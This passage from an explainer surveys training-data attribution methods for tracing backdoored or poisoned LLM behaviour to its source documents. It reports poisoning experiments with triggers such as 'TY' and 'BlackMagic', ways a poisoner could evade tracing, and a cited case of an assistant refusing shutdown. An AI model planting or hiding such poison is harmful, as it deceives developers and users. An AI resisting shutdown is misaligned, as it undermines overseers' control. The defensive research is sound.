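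The developer needs a trained model to run these checks, but it doesn't have to be the finished one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. A developer might pause pretraining early, extract the directions and use them to screen the rest of the corpus, though directions that can steer a model may not rank documents well.

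Wang and colleagues' method took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of the fine-tuning it replaced. Chen, Lee and colleagues' forecaster needs only one report per dataset, which it can reuse for every model and kind of misbehaviour. But their datasets had 1,000 examples each. Screening 260 million documents in batches of that size would require 260,000 reports, and if the 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random, almost every batch with any poison would have only one poisoned document.

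## How does training-data attribution work?

A few hundred poisoned documents can slip past every check made before training, but if the model later produces a bad output, a developer can try to trace it back to the training data. Suppose a model insists that HP printers are better than Epson printers. The developer can search for training documents that make the same claim, or try to find out which documents led the model to make it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. The two can identify different documents, since the model might have made the claim even without a document that repeats it, and a document that never mentions printers may have contributed to the answer.

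### Searching for matching text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, including the post-training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

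The search is fast because the researchers sorted the corpus in advance. Their index lists every position in the corpus in the order of the text that begins there, much as a dictionary lists words. Finding a phrase takes about 40 steps, since each step halves the part of the list still to be searched. If the phrase is missing, its neighbours in the list show how much of its beginning does appear in the corpus. One lookup for each starting point in the answer is therefore enough to find the longest match. OLMoTrace then works as follows:

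1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to appear by chance, judging by how common their tokens are. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, a standard keyword-search score that gives more weight to rare words.

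A language-model judge rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation. The user can see the original web address of most pretraining documents, which is where a provenance check would begin.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output or that the output is true. A common phrase may appear in thousands of harmless documents, and OLMoTrace fetches ten at random. It also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points (out of 100) lower than a rival method at ranking the true source first. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. An attacker who used a language model to reword every planted document would cause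 the same problem.

For many backdoors, the text to search for is the trigger, which is in the prompt, but OLMoTrace searches only for stretches of text from the model's answer. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues produces random tokens that need not match anything in the poisoned documents, and the output of their German backdoor would match ordinary German web pages. A developer who suspects a particular trigger could look it up directly in OLMoTrace's index.

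### What would have happened without the document?

Here, a document caused an output if the model would have been less likely to produce that output without the document in its training data. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document and compare the results, but doing this for each of 260 million documents is not feasible. Testing every combination would be even harder, since N documents have 2^N combinations.

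Influence functions estimate the result of retraining from the finished model alone. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adapted them to large language models. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N documents. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document z. At the minimum, the slope of J is zero: ∇J(θ) = 0.
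2. Now give document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves by some small amount Δ, to the point where the slope of this new total is zero.
3. Near the old minimum, the slope of J is approximately HΔ, where H is the curvature of J. The slope of z's own loss hardly changes over such a short distance. So HΔ + ε·∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z).
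4. Any measure f of the model's behaviour changes by its own slope multiplied by Δ:

change in f ≈ −ε · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For a bad output, f is usually the logarithm of the probability the model gives that output. The gradient ∇f(θ) is a list with one number per parameter, each showing how fast f would rise if that parameter increased. ∇L(z) is the same kind of list for the loss on document z. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change, and its inverse H⁻¹ converts the gradient for document z into a change in the parameters. The symbol ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. Setting ε to −1/N removes the document.

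The formula needs an f with a slope, which is hard to define when the complaint is that the model "sounds malicious". *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround in which the developer has the model answer a prompt several times and a language-model judge scores each answer for the behaviour. A second formula, borrowed from reinforcement learning, then combines the scores with the answers' probabilities to produce an f that has a slope.

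### Why copies hide one another

The formula is accurate for very small changes in weight, but removing a document is a bigger change. A model with one parameter is enough to show the error. Let θ be an estimate of the mean of 1, 1, 1 and 9, with the loss ½(θ − z)². Training gives θ = 3, the curvature H is 1, and the slope of the loss on the 9 is 3 − 9 = −6. With f equal to θ itself and ε = −1/4, the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the estimate by

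−(−1/4) × (−6) = −1.5

The true change is −2, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 1.

Now suppose the data contain two 9s: 1, 1, 1, 9, 9. The mean is 4.2, and the formula gives each 9 a score of −0.96. Adding the two scores predicts a change of −1.92 if both are removed, but the true change is −3.2. Exact retraining without each 9 separately would also underestimate the change, because removing either one alone changes the mean by −1.2, and the two changes add up to only −2.4. In each case the remaining 9 keeps the mean high, so the individual scores don't capture the full effect of removing both.

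The scores still correctly identify the 9s as the numbers raising the estimate, since the formula predicts that removing a 1 would increase it by 0.64. But their sum understates the effect of removing both 9s. In this example, the shortfall equals the share of the data removed, which is 25% in the first case and 40% in the second. If a backdoor behaved like a mean, the shortfall would be negligible for 250 documents among 260 million.

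A backdoor's effect isn't proportional to the number of poisoned documents. In an experiment with a backdoor that made models output gibberish, 100 poisoned documents failed to install it and 250 succeeded. If an attacker plants 500, removing any one of them leaves 499, and the backdoor works as well as before. Each document's effect is then close to zero, even though removing all 500 would prevent the attack. A low attribution score therefore doesn't show that a document is harmless, and the developer can't add up the scores to find out how many documents to remove. It makes more sense to treat a high-scoring document as a lead and look for others like it, including those with lower scores.

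### Making the formula affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are unrelated to the gradients at the layer's output. The layer's part of the Hessian then breaks down into two much smaller matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients do. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, this replaces about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries with 272 million. The eigenvalue correction reduces the resulting error. It keeps the main directions of variation from the two small matrices but uses real gradients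 to remeasure the variation along each one.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. These were about as accurate as scores from the usual iterative method, which can need thousands of passes. The scores covered only the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a language model's parameters.

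The other factor, ∇L(z), still has to be computed for every document. Doing this for a whole corpus takes as much computation as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat it for every output under investigation. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. In one, they ran a keyword search first and computed gradients only for the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the output. In the other, they compressed the gradients of many outputs so that a single pass over the documents could serve all of them. Even with these shortcuts, they searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

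The keyword shortcut can discard the most influential documents, especially for a large model. Grosse and colleagues looked for the sources of an answer in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top documents merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top documents included a science-fiction scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert, both of which a keyword filter might have dropped.

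The scores also depended on word order. A document had a significant score only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced the score almost to zero.

TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids the Hessian altogether. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe it as adding up the similarity between two gradients over several checkpoints from the training run:

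score = Σ η_t · ∇L(q, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

Here q is the output under investigation, θ_t are the parameters at checkpoint t, and η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A training step on document z moves the parameters down the slope of z's loss, and if q's loss slopes the same way, the step also makes q more likely. TracIn needs checkpoints from the original training run, which outsiders seldom have.

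Storing the gradients is another problem, because each contains one number per model parameter. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. This random projection approximately preserves the similarity between gradients, so the developer can compute the short lists once and save them for every later question.

In a fact-tracing test, *TRAK* (2023) fine-tuned a language model on a set of abstracts, then searched for the text behind facts the model had learned only from that fine-tuning. The search covered only a few hundred candidates per fact, and the method did much worse in a larger search.

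### Influence across a whole pretraining corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) repeated the small test in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, then used TRAK to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.401 to 0.001.

Their own method, TrackStar, combines several earlier corrections. For each document, it does the following:

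1. Compute the gradient of the loss and divide each entry by its typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Correct for curvature, and reduce the weight of directions that all the test questions share, such as those for the wording "is located in the following country".
4. Scale the list to length one, so that long documents with large gradients don't automatically rank high.

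The influence score is the similarity between the document's list and the list for the output. Chang and colleagues pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on English C4, a corpus of 160 billion tokens, and computed a list for each of its 365 million passages. The index of these lists took up 87 terabytes.

They then searched for the sources of 5,415 facts. They measured a retrieved passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording how much the probability of the answer rose. The table compares TrackStar with BM25, with Gecko (which matches texts by meaning) and with two simpler gradient methods.

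| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Gradient similarity, without scaling to length one | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient similarity, with scaling | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

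Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but taking one extra training step on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much. This test favours gradient methods, because the similarity of two gradients estimates the effect of such a step. It also measures the effect of seeing a passage again. Retraining the model without the passages was too expensive, so Chang and colleagues did not show that removing them would have changed its answers.

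Many of the influential passages do not state the fact the model was asked about. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names involved. Some passages that don't state the fact still support a reasonable guess. When asked for the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the model could draw on a passage saying that he was born in Amsterdam. To work out where an Ethiopian man had died, it seems to have relied on a page about someone else with the same first name. Other results are noise, such as the top passage for "Cadillac was formed in the city of Detroit", which advertises a comedy podcast.

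Someone investigating a false answer would usually find even less. For the 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, only 7.1% of the top passages stated its answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. The other wrong answers mostly looked like guesses from partial information. A planted falsehood should be easier to trace, because the attacker has to state or imply it somewhere. TrackStar's results also came closer to the passages that state the fact when models were larger or trained longer, which is encouraging for the much larger models in use today.

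### What it costs in 2026

Attribution software can now handle large models. On one machine with eight A100 processors, Quirke and colleagues' library, Bergson, computed gradient similarity for a 72-billion-parameter model and EK-FAC scores for a 14-billion-parameter model. In September 2026, Liu, Zhou and colleagues reported that their library, dattri-LLM, was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. It ran several methods on a 110-billion-parameter model using four newer H200 processors.

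Those tests used large models but little data. In the speed comparison, each run of dattri-LLM scored 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is more than 50 million times as large. Storing compressed gradients for that corpus would take about 8,000 terabytes if they used as much space per token as Chang and colleagues' index, and computing them would still take about as much computation as pretraining.

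A developer can save on storage or on computation, but each saving has a drawback. Bergson can score documents as it reads them and keep only the scores, which takes little storage, but every new batch of suspicious outputs then needs another pass over the corpus. It can also record gradients during training, which adds an estimated 17% to the running time. The developer would have to choose this before training, when there is no bad output to investigate. The recorded gradients would also come from the model at each training step, not from the finished model that misbehaved.

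A small model can approximate the slow gradient calculation. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a text encoder with 68 million parameters to predict which examples would have similar gradients in a model with 4 billion. The encoder was 35 times as fast as a leading method that computes compressed gradients on the large model itself. In another test, it took about two minutes, plus four minutes of preparation, to search 10,000 conversations for 66 toxic examples. Its accuracy came close to that of a gradient method that took 80 minutes. But the encoder did much worse on data unlike its own training examples, which is a serious weakness for finding unfamiliar poison.

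For a large corpus, the practical approach is still to narrow the search by keyword, source or date, then compute influence scores only for the documents that remain. This misses any influential document that the initial search excluded.

### How accurate the estimates are

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, because many parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

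Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the results of retraining. They used rank correlation, where 1 means both rank the examples in the same order and 0 means no relation. For a tiny network that classifies flowers, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but only 0.51 without it. The correlation was lower for deeper and wider networks. On handwritten digits, it fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 for one with 50 layers. On ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15.

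The ImageNet result may be partly due to how the scores were tested. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million changes very little, and Basu and colleagues found that training for longer on all the data could shift the loss on a test image by more than the removal would. The small network on digits also gave better results for the highest-scoring examples than for lower-ranked ones, which is somewhat reassuring for a developer who mainly needs the top of the list. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined how the scores were validated.

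In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) broke the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts and found that errors in the calculation were the smaller ones. Most of the disagreement arose because influence functions estimate the effect of a different change, in which someone takes the finished model and makes it slightly worse at predicting one document, while keeping its parameters and its predictions on everything else close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call the model's response to this change the proximal Bregman response function.

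In one test that removed single examples from the training data of a small network for handwritten digits, the influence scores had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch but 0.98 with this other quantity. For a 20-layer network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. In a small language model, the scores differed from retraining mainly because training had stopped early, as it also does for large models in practice.

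Bae and colleagues argue that the scores are still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. That is reasonable, because a document that the finished model relies on for a bad output is worth reading. But the scores are a poor guide to what will happen if a developer deletes documents and retrains the model. The calculation itself also became much less accurate as Bae and colleagues removed more examples at once, and removing poison usually means removing many documents.

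Methods that follow the course of training do not need to assume that it reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing methods of this kind assume plain gradient descent. Developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum between steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and tested it by leaving an example out of one training step and replaying the rest of the run. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

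The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. The error is therefore likely to be larger in pretraining, which usually uses a higher learning rate and many more steps than fine-tuning. A poisoned document that the model read early in a long run would be among the hardest to score accurately.

Quirke and colleagues compared four attribution methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data, and checked how well each method's summed scores predicted the results.

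| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, with approximations in between | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is almost perfect here, so adding up individual scores can work well when the removed documents are a random mixture. Copies of the same poison are harder to handle, as the two 9s illustrate. MAGIC also requires carrying out the training run itself, saving its state along the way, and then working backwards through it. This is feasible for fine-tuning but hardly feasible for a run that took a thousand processors weeks. TrackStar, which has been used to search a whole pretraining corpus, was the least accurate of the four.

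Even a modest correlation can be useful if deleting the top-ranked text has the desired effect. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 7-billion-parameter model on text related to biological weapons and used MAGIC to score every token. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

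Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which scoring whole documents worked less well than scoring individual tokens. The model had 160 million parameters and had learned to write toxic text. Deleting the top 10% of documents by EK-FAC score cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them cut it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with shared function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored tokens instead and trained the model to avoid the worst 2%, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Token scores should also suit planted comments better than page scores do, because a planted comment is only a small part of its page.

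## Does attribution find the poison once a bad output is known?

Attribution scores predict the results of retraining only roughly, but an investigator just needs the poisoned documents to rank near the top. To test whether they do, researchers plant poison in a dataset, train a model on it until the model misbehaves, and count how many planted examples each method ranks highly. So far they have planted the poison in fine-tuning data.

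### A trigger word among 5,000 examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from Alpaca. In 5% of the examples, they put a trigger token, "TY", before the request and changed the sentiment of the answer. The backdoor worked on over 99% of prompts with the trigger. They used several gradient methods and their own method, RepT, to trace the bad outputs back to the training data.

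RepT compares activations instead of parameter gradients. For each training example, and for the bad output, it takes two lists of numbers from one layer of the model:

1. The activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which shows how those activations would have to change to fit the answer better.

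It joins the two lists and scores influence as the cosine similarity between the training example's joined list and the bad output's.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of poison. One dataset had 250 answers to harmful requests among 5,000 examples, and another had 100 false statements among 1,000, such as that the symbol for silver is Na. The table shows how much of the poison each method found for Llama-2-7B when it could pick exactly as many examples as the researchers had planted.

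| Method | Backdoor | Harmful answers | False statements about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 5.8% | 10.0% | 34.7% |
| TracIn | 6.2% | 13.2% | 36.7% |
| LESS (compares compressed gradients scaled to equal length) | 7.2% | 24.0% | 17.7% |
| RepT | 99.8% | 98.8% | 93.9% |

On the backdoor, the gradient methods were barely better than chance. Li and colleagues say this is because a single example's effect is spread thinly over billions of parameters, and because short answers produce large gradients, which push them up the ranking whatever they contain. RepT was also much faster than LESS, taking 26 minutes instead of 140 hours on a 7-billion-parameter model with all its parameters fine-tuned. On a 70-billion-parameter model, 98.5% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful.

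RepT scored near-perfectly on the backdoor, but the task was easy because all the poisoned examples began with the same odd token, as did the prompt under investigation. A keyword search for "TY" would probably have found them all, but the comparison did not include one. RepT also requires a clear boundary between prompt and answer, which web pages don't have.

Some developers fine-tune a commercial model through its maker's interface, so they have the fine-tuning data but can't see the model's activations or gradients. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, offer a method for this case. The developer makes K slightly different versions of the model by training each on a random part of the data, then records the loss L of every example under every version. The score for training example i and output j is the covariance of their losses:

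score = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (L_i(θ_k) − average L_i) × (L_j(θ_k) − average L_j)

The sum runs over the K model versions, and θ_k is version k. The score is high when the versions that learned example i well also assign output j a higher probability, because both losses are then lower in the same versions.

Pan and colleagues tested attribution on GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 of which contained the word "BlackMagic" and had a fixed refusal as the answer. With 50 versions of each model, the top-ranked examples for a triggered refusal consistently included poisoned ones. But the researchers show only a few sample queries and give no success rate. Because one example in ten was poisoned, ten random picks would include at least one poisoned example about 65% of the time.

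### Harmless uses of the same trigger

A keyword search fails when the trigger also appears in harmless documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who also developed RepT, built such a case in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, each with an explanation followed by the answer. A note that a "calibration protocol" was active led to a wrong answer if the question came from a "Review Set", but not if it came from a "Practice Set". The data included 500 poisoned examples, 500 harmless ones with the same trigger, and 4,000 with no trigger. After training, the backdoor worked on 80.9% of the prompts meant to set it off, and the model stayed about 94% accurate on the others.

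The researchers tested four gradient methods and, for each, varied *f*, the quantity in the influence formula that represents the bad behaviour. They then deleted the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. The table shows results for TracIn, the best of the four.

| What *f* measures | Share of the poison deleted | Share of the harmless trigger examples deleted | Attack success rate after retraining |
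|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 2.9% | 56.3% |
| Loss on the explanation only | 11.3% | 11.8% | 79.5% |
| The model's raw score for the wrong answer | 84.3% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| That score minus the best competing answer's | 74.7% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Nothing (random deletion) | 10.5% | 10.2% | 80.9% |
| Nothing (deletion of exactly the poison) | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |

The choice of *f* mattered so much because the poisoned examples had correct explanations and wrong final answers, so averaging the loss over the whole response mostly measured the explanation. Some of the poor results for gradient methods in the RepT tests may have the same cause. RepT might do worse here because it uses the first token of the response, and these responses all begin with the word "Explanation". Li and colleagues did not test it on this dataset.

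No single *f* works for every kind of poison. In another of their datasets, some examples had a wrong answer and others had an explanation copied from a different question. Using the answer's score as *f* worked better for finding wrong answers, while using the loss on the explanation worked better for finding copied explanations. An investigator therefore has to know which part of the output is wrong, which is easy for a wrong answer but harder for a subtle slant.

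The deletion results are encouraging because attribution did not have to find all the poison to remove the backdoor. Deleting 75% of the poison left about 125 examples, and the backdoor disappeared. Deleting 24%, the best result for LESS, left about 380 and had no effect. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, though the minimum surely varies between attacks.

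TracIn did almost as well on Gemma-2-9B, but only 47% of its top 500 examples for Llama-3.1-8B were poisoned. The backdoor was also less effective on Llama, with a success rate of 49%.

Attribution also failed without both the triggered prompt and the wrong answer. TracIn scored 0.87 when the researchers gave it both, on a scale where a random ranking scores about 0.1 and a perfect one scores 1. When they removed the trigger, used the correct answer, or did both, no gradient method scored above 0.31. An investigator who knows only that the model sometimes gets science questions wrong would be unlikely to find the poison.

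### Tracing insecure code to its source

Investigators can also look for training documents that resemble the bad output, without using influence scores. Shan and colleagues named this kind of investigation "poison forensics" in a 2022 paper on neural networks. Their approach uses clustering. When Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied it to code-completion programs in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, it did poorly, missing between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack.

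Gao and colleagues studied attacks that teach such a program to suggest insecure code. They mixed 20 poisoned files (140 for one attack) with 80,000 clean ones from GitHub and fine-tuned a model on them. Their method, CodeTracer, starts from a user's report of an insecure suggestion and has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, describes what makes the suggestion unsafe and extracts the offending lines.
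2. A small code encoder compares those lines with every function in every training file and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches.
3. GPT-4.1 reads each of the 500 files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

Across eight attacks and three kinds of security hole, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. In one typical case it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. After the researchers deleted the flagged files, the attacks worked at most 3% of the time. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

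CodeTracer also remained effective against attackers who knew how it worked. Padding the malicious functions with irrelevant code did not hide them, and neither did comments written to mislead GPT-4.1. The method still worked when the clean data grew to 8 million files and the amount of poison stayed the same.

This success depends on the output resembling its cause. These attacks make a model write a particular insecure line by putting that line, or a disguised version of it, in the training files, so the bad suggestion gives the investigator a sample of the poison. The same would be true of a planted claim about printers, because the documents have to state or imply the claim. But if a model picked up a love of cats from lists of numbers, the lists would contain no text about cats to match with the output.

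CodeTracer may also find ordinary files that contain the same mistake, because many programmers write insecure code by accident. The investigator may be happy to delete those files too, but can't conclude that somebody planted them.

### When the cause looks nothing like the output

Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether attribution works when a bad output doesn't resemble the training data that caused it, because training on insecure code can cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested whether gradients connect such answers to the code. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from each of two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then scored those examples, and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, by how similar their gradients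 were to those of the harmful answers.

In the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen, so in Mistral, insecure examples tended to score higher only after the model had become misaligned.

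The Mistral result shows that attribution can connect a harmful output to training examples on a different subject, which neither a keyword search nor CodeTracer could do. But it is far too imprecise to pick out a few documents. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, an investigator who wanted to catch half of the insecure examples would also flag about 6% of the secure ones. At that rate, a search of a billion secure documents would flag about 60 million of them.

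The link also depended on the model. When Reddy and colleagues used Mistral to compare the code with Qwen's harmful answers, it still ranked the insecure example higher 83.2% of the time. When they used Qwen with Mistral's answers, it ranked the insecure example higher only 24.7% of the time.

They also tried the method on Tülu 3, a public post-training dataset with 939,343 examples and no known poison. They deleted the 20% of examples with gradients most like those of unsafe answers and trained small models on the rest. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the success rate of prompts designed to overcome its refusals fell from 47.7% to 37%. When a language-model judge chose the 20% instead, the rate barely fell, to 47.3%. The gradients therefore contain information that the judge missed. But the nearly 190,000 deleted examples included word problems and failed attempts to run code,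 and the researchers do not claim to know which of them had made the model more vulnerable.

The experiment that Matlin and colleagues describe, in which token scores helped to reduce toxicity far more than document scores did, comes from *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025). The two results are not directly comparable, because the document test only deleted text, while the token test also penalised the model for predicting the flagged tokens. Coalson and colleagues added the penalty because they think deletion is not enough when other toxic text remains. The penalty also raised perplexity on clean text, from 17.8 to 23.0 in a Llama model with a billion parameters.

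Choosing documents with an ordinary toxicity classifier worked better than choosing them by influence score. When the researchers replaced the documents selected with the classifier with clean text, the share of prompts that led to toxic output fell from 56% to 30%. This is a best case, because they used the same classifier to judge the outputs. Still, a developer who can recognise the harmful text directly has little reason to use influence scores on whole documents.

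One of their improvements could help with backdoors. They subtract each token's influence on harmless outputs from its influence on toxic ones, which cancels the effect of common words:

score = influence on toxic outputs − influence on harmless outputs

For a backdoor, the natural comparison is the model's answer to the same prompt without the trigger. Subtracting each training document's influence on that answer from its influence on the bad output should remove much of what the two prompts share and leave mainly the effect of the trigger.

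### What helps a poisoner avoid being traced

Attribution starts from a bad output, but a backdoored model produces that output only when the prompt contains the trigger, so people who don't know the trigger are unlikely to see it. Users will eventually see a planted opinion about printers. If a backdoor makes an agent run a malicious command, only the victims may see it happen, and they might not connect the damage with the model. If someone reports the incident, developers who keep records of conversations could look up the prompt.

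A user's report of a bad output may be false. Gao and colleagues assume that users are honest, but point out that an attacker could invent an incident. A company might do this to get a competitor's documents removed from the training data. Human review would catch some false reports, and the developer could also check whether the model produces the reported output.

Many copies of the same poison share its effect, so removing one of them changes almost nothing, as in the example with two 9s. In experiments with planted poison, this has been less of a problem than it sounds, because RepT, TracIn and CodeTracer all score training examples by some kind of similarity to the bad output, and a similar example scores high however many others there are. CodeTracer remained accurate when the researchers increased the number of poisoned files from 20 to 320. Copies are a bigger problem for methods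 that estimate the effect of removing each document, and for an investigator who wants to know how many documents to delete.

An investigator also has to judge whether the top-ranked documents caused the bad output. This is easy if they all contain the same insecure line of code. With poison like Phantom Transfer, however, they might be short, sensible answers that nobody would suspect. The investigator could then check only by deleting them and retraining the model, which is practical after fine-tuning but not after pretraining.

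Attribution scores are noisy. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the scores changed with the random starting parameters and the order of the training data. One study it cites concludes that developers should trust a score only if it stays consistent across training runs, but nobody repeats a large pretraining run to check this.

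People can also manipulate scores deliberately. Most research on this concerns payment, because some proposals would pay data owners according to their influence on a model. In experiments with image classifiers and text generators, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, showed two ways a data provider could increase these payments. One method exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to give unusual examples high scores, and it raised payments by 185% to 643%. The other raised them by at least 200%. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) considers a setting where one party supplies the data and another trains the model and computes the scores, and shows that the scores of chosen examples can be manipulated.

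Unlike a paid supplier, a poisoner would want low scores for their own documents or high scores for somebody else's. Inflating the scores of innocent documents until they outrank the poison might achieve this without changing the poison. The payment studies did not test this, and a web poisoner would usually know much less about the model than a paid supplier does. But the studies do show that a high score doesn't prove a document caused the bad output. Attribution research has given the problem little attention overall, according to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026).

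### Scoring sources instead of documents

Several of these problems shrink if the developer combines the scores of all documents from the same source. A source's total includes the effect of every copy it published, and averaging reduces noise. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the insecure and secure examples in the Mistral test had average scores about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The average of 250 independent scores varies about 16 times less than a single score, so the average for a site with 250 such documents would differ from a clean site's by about 25 times the random variation. Even the weak Qwen result would give a gap of about six times the random variation, enough to pick out one site among a million.

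Real websites would be harder to separate. Pages on one site share a subject and a style, so their scores rise and fall together and averaging removes less of the noise. A site about network security might score high even if none of its pages were poisoned. The developer would also need to have recorded which site each document came from. If an attacker left one comment on each of 250 sites, no single site would stand out, though grouping documents by account, owner or registration date would catch some of these attackers.

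Researchers have tried similar tracing in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the updates. Gao and colleagues cite studies that try to identify the participants responsible for a misclassification, usually by storing gradient information during training. A participant who sends updates is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous web page, but a language model developer could treat each website or data supplier as a participant.

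### 250 documents among a billion

The table compares these tests with the task of finding 250 poisoned documents in a web corpus.

| Test | Examples to find | Total examples | One in |
|---|---|---|---|
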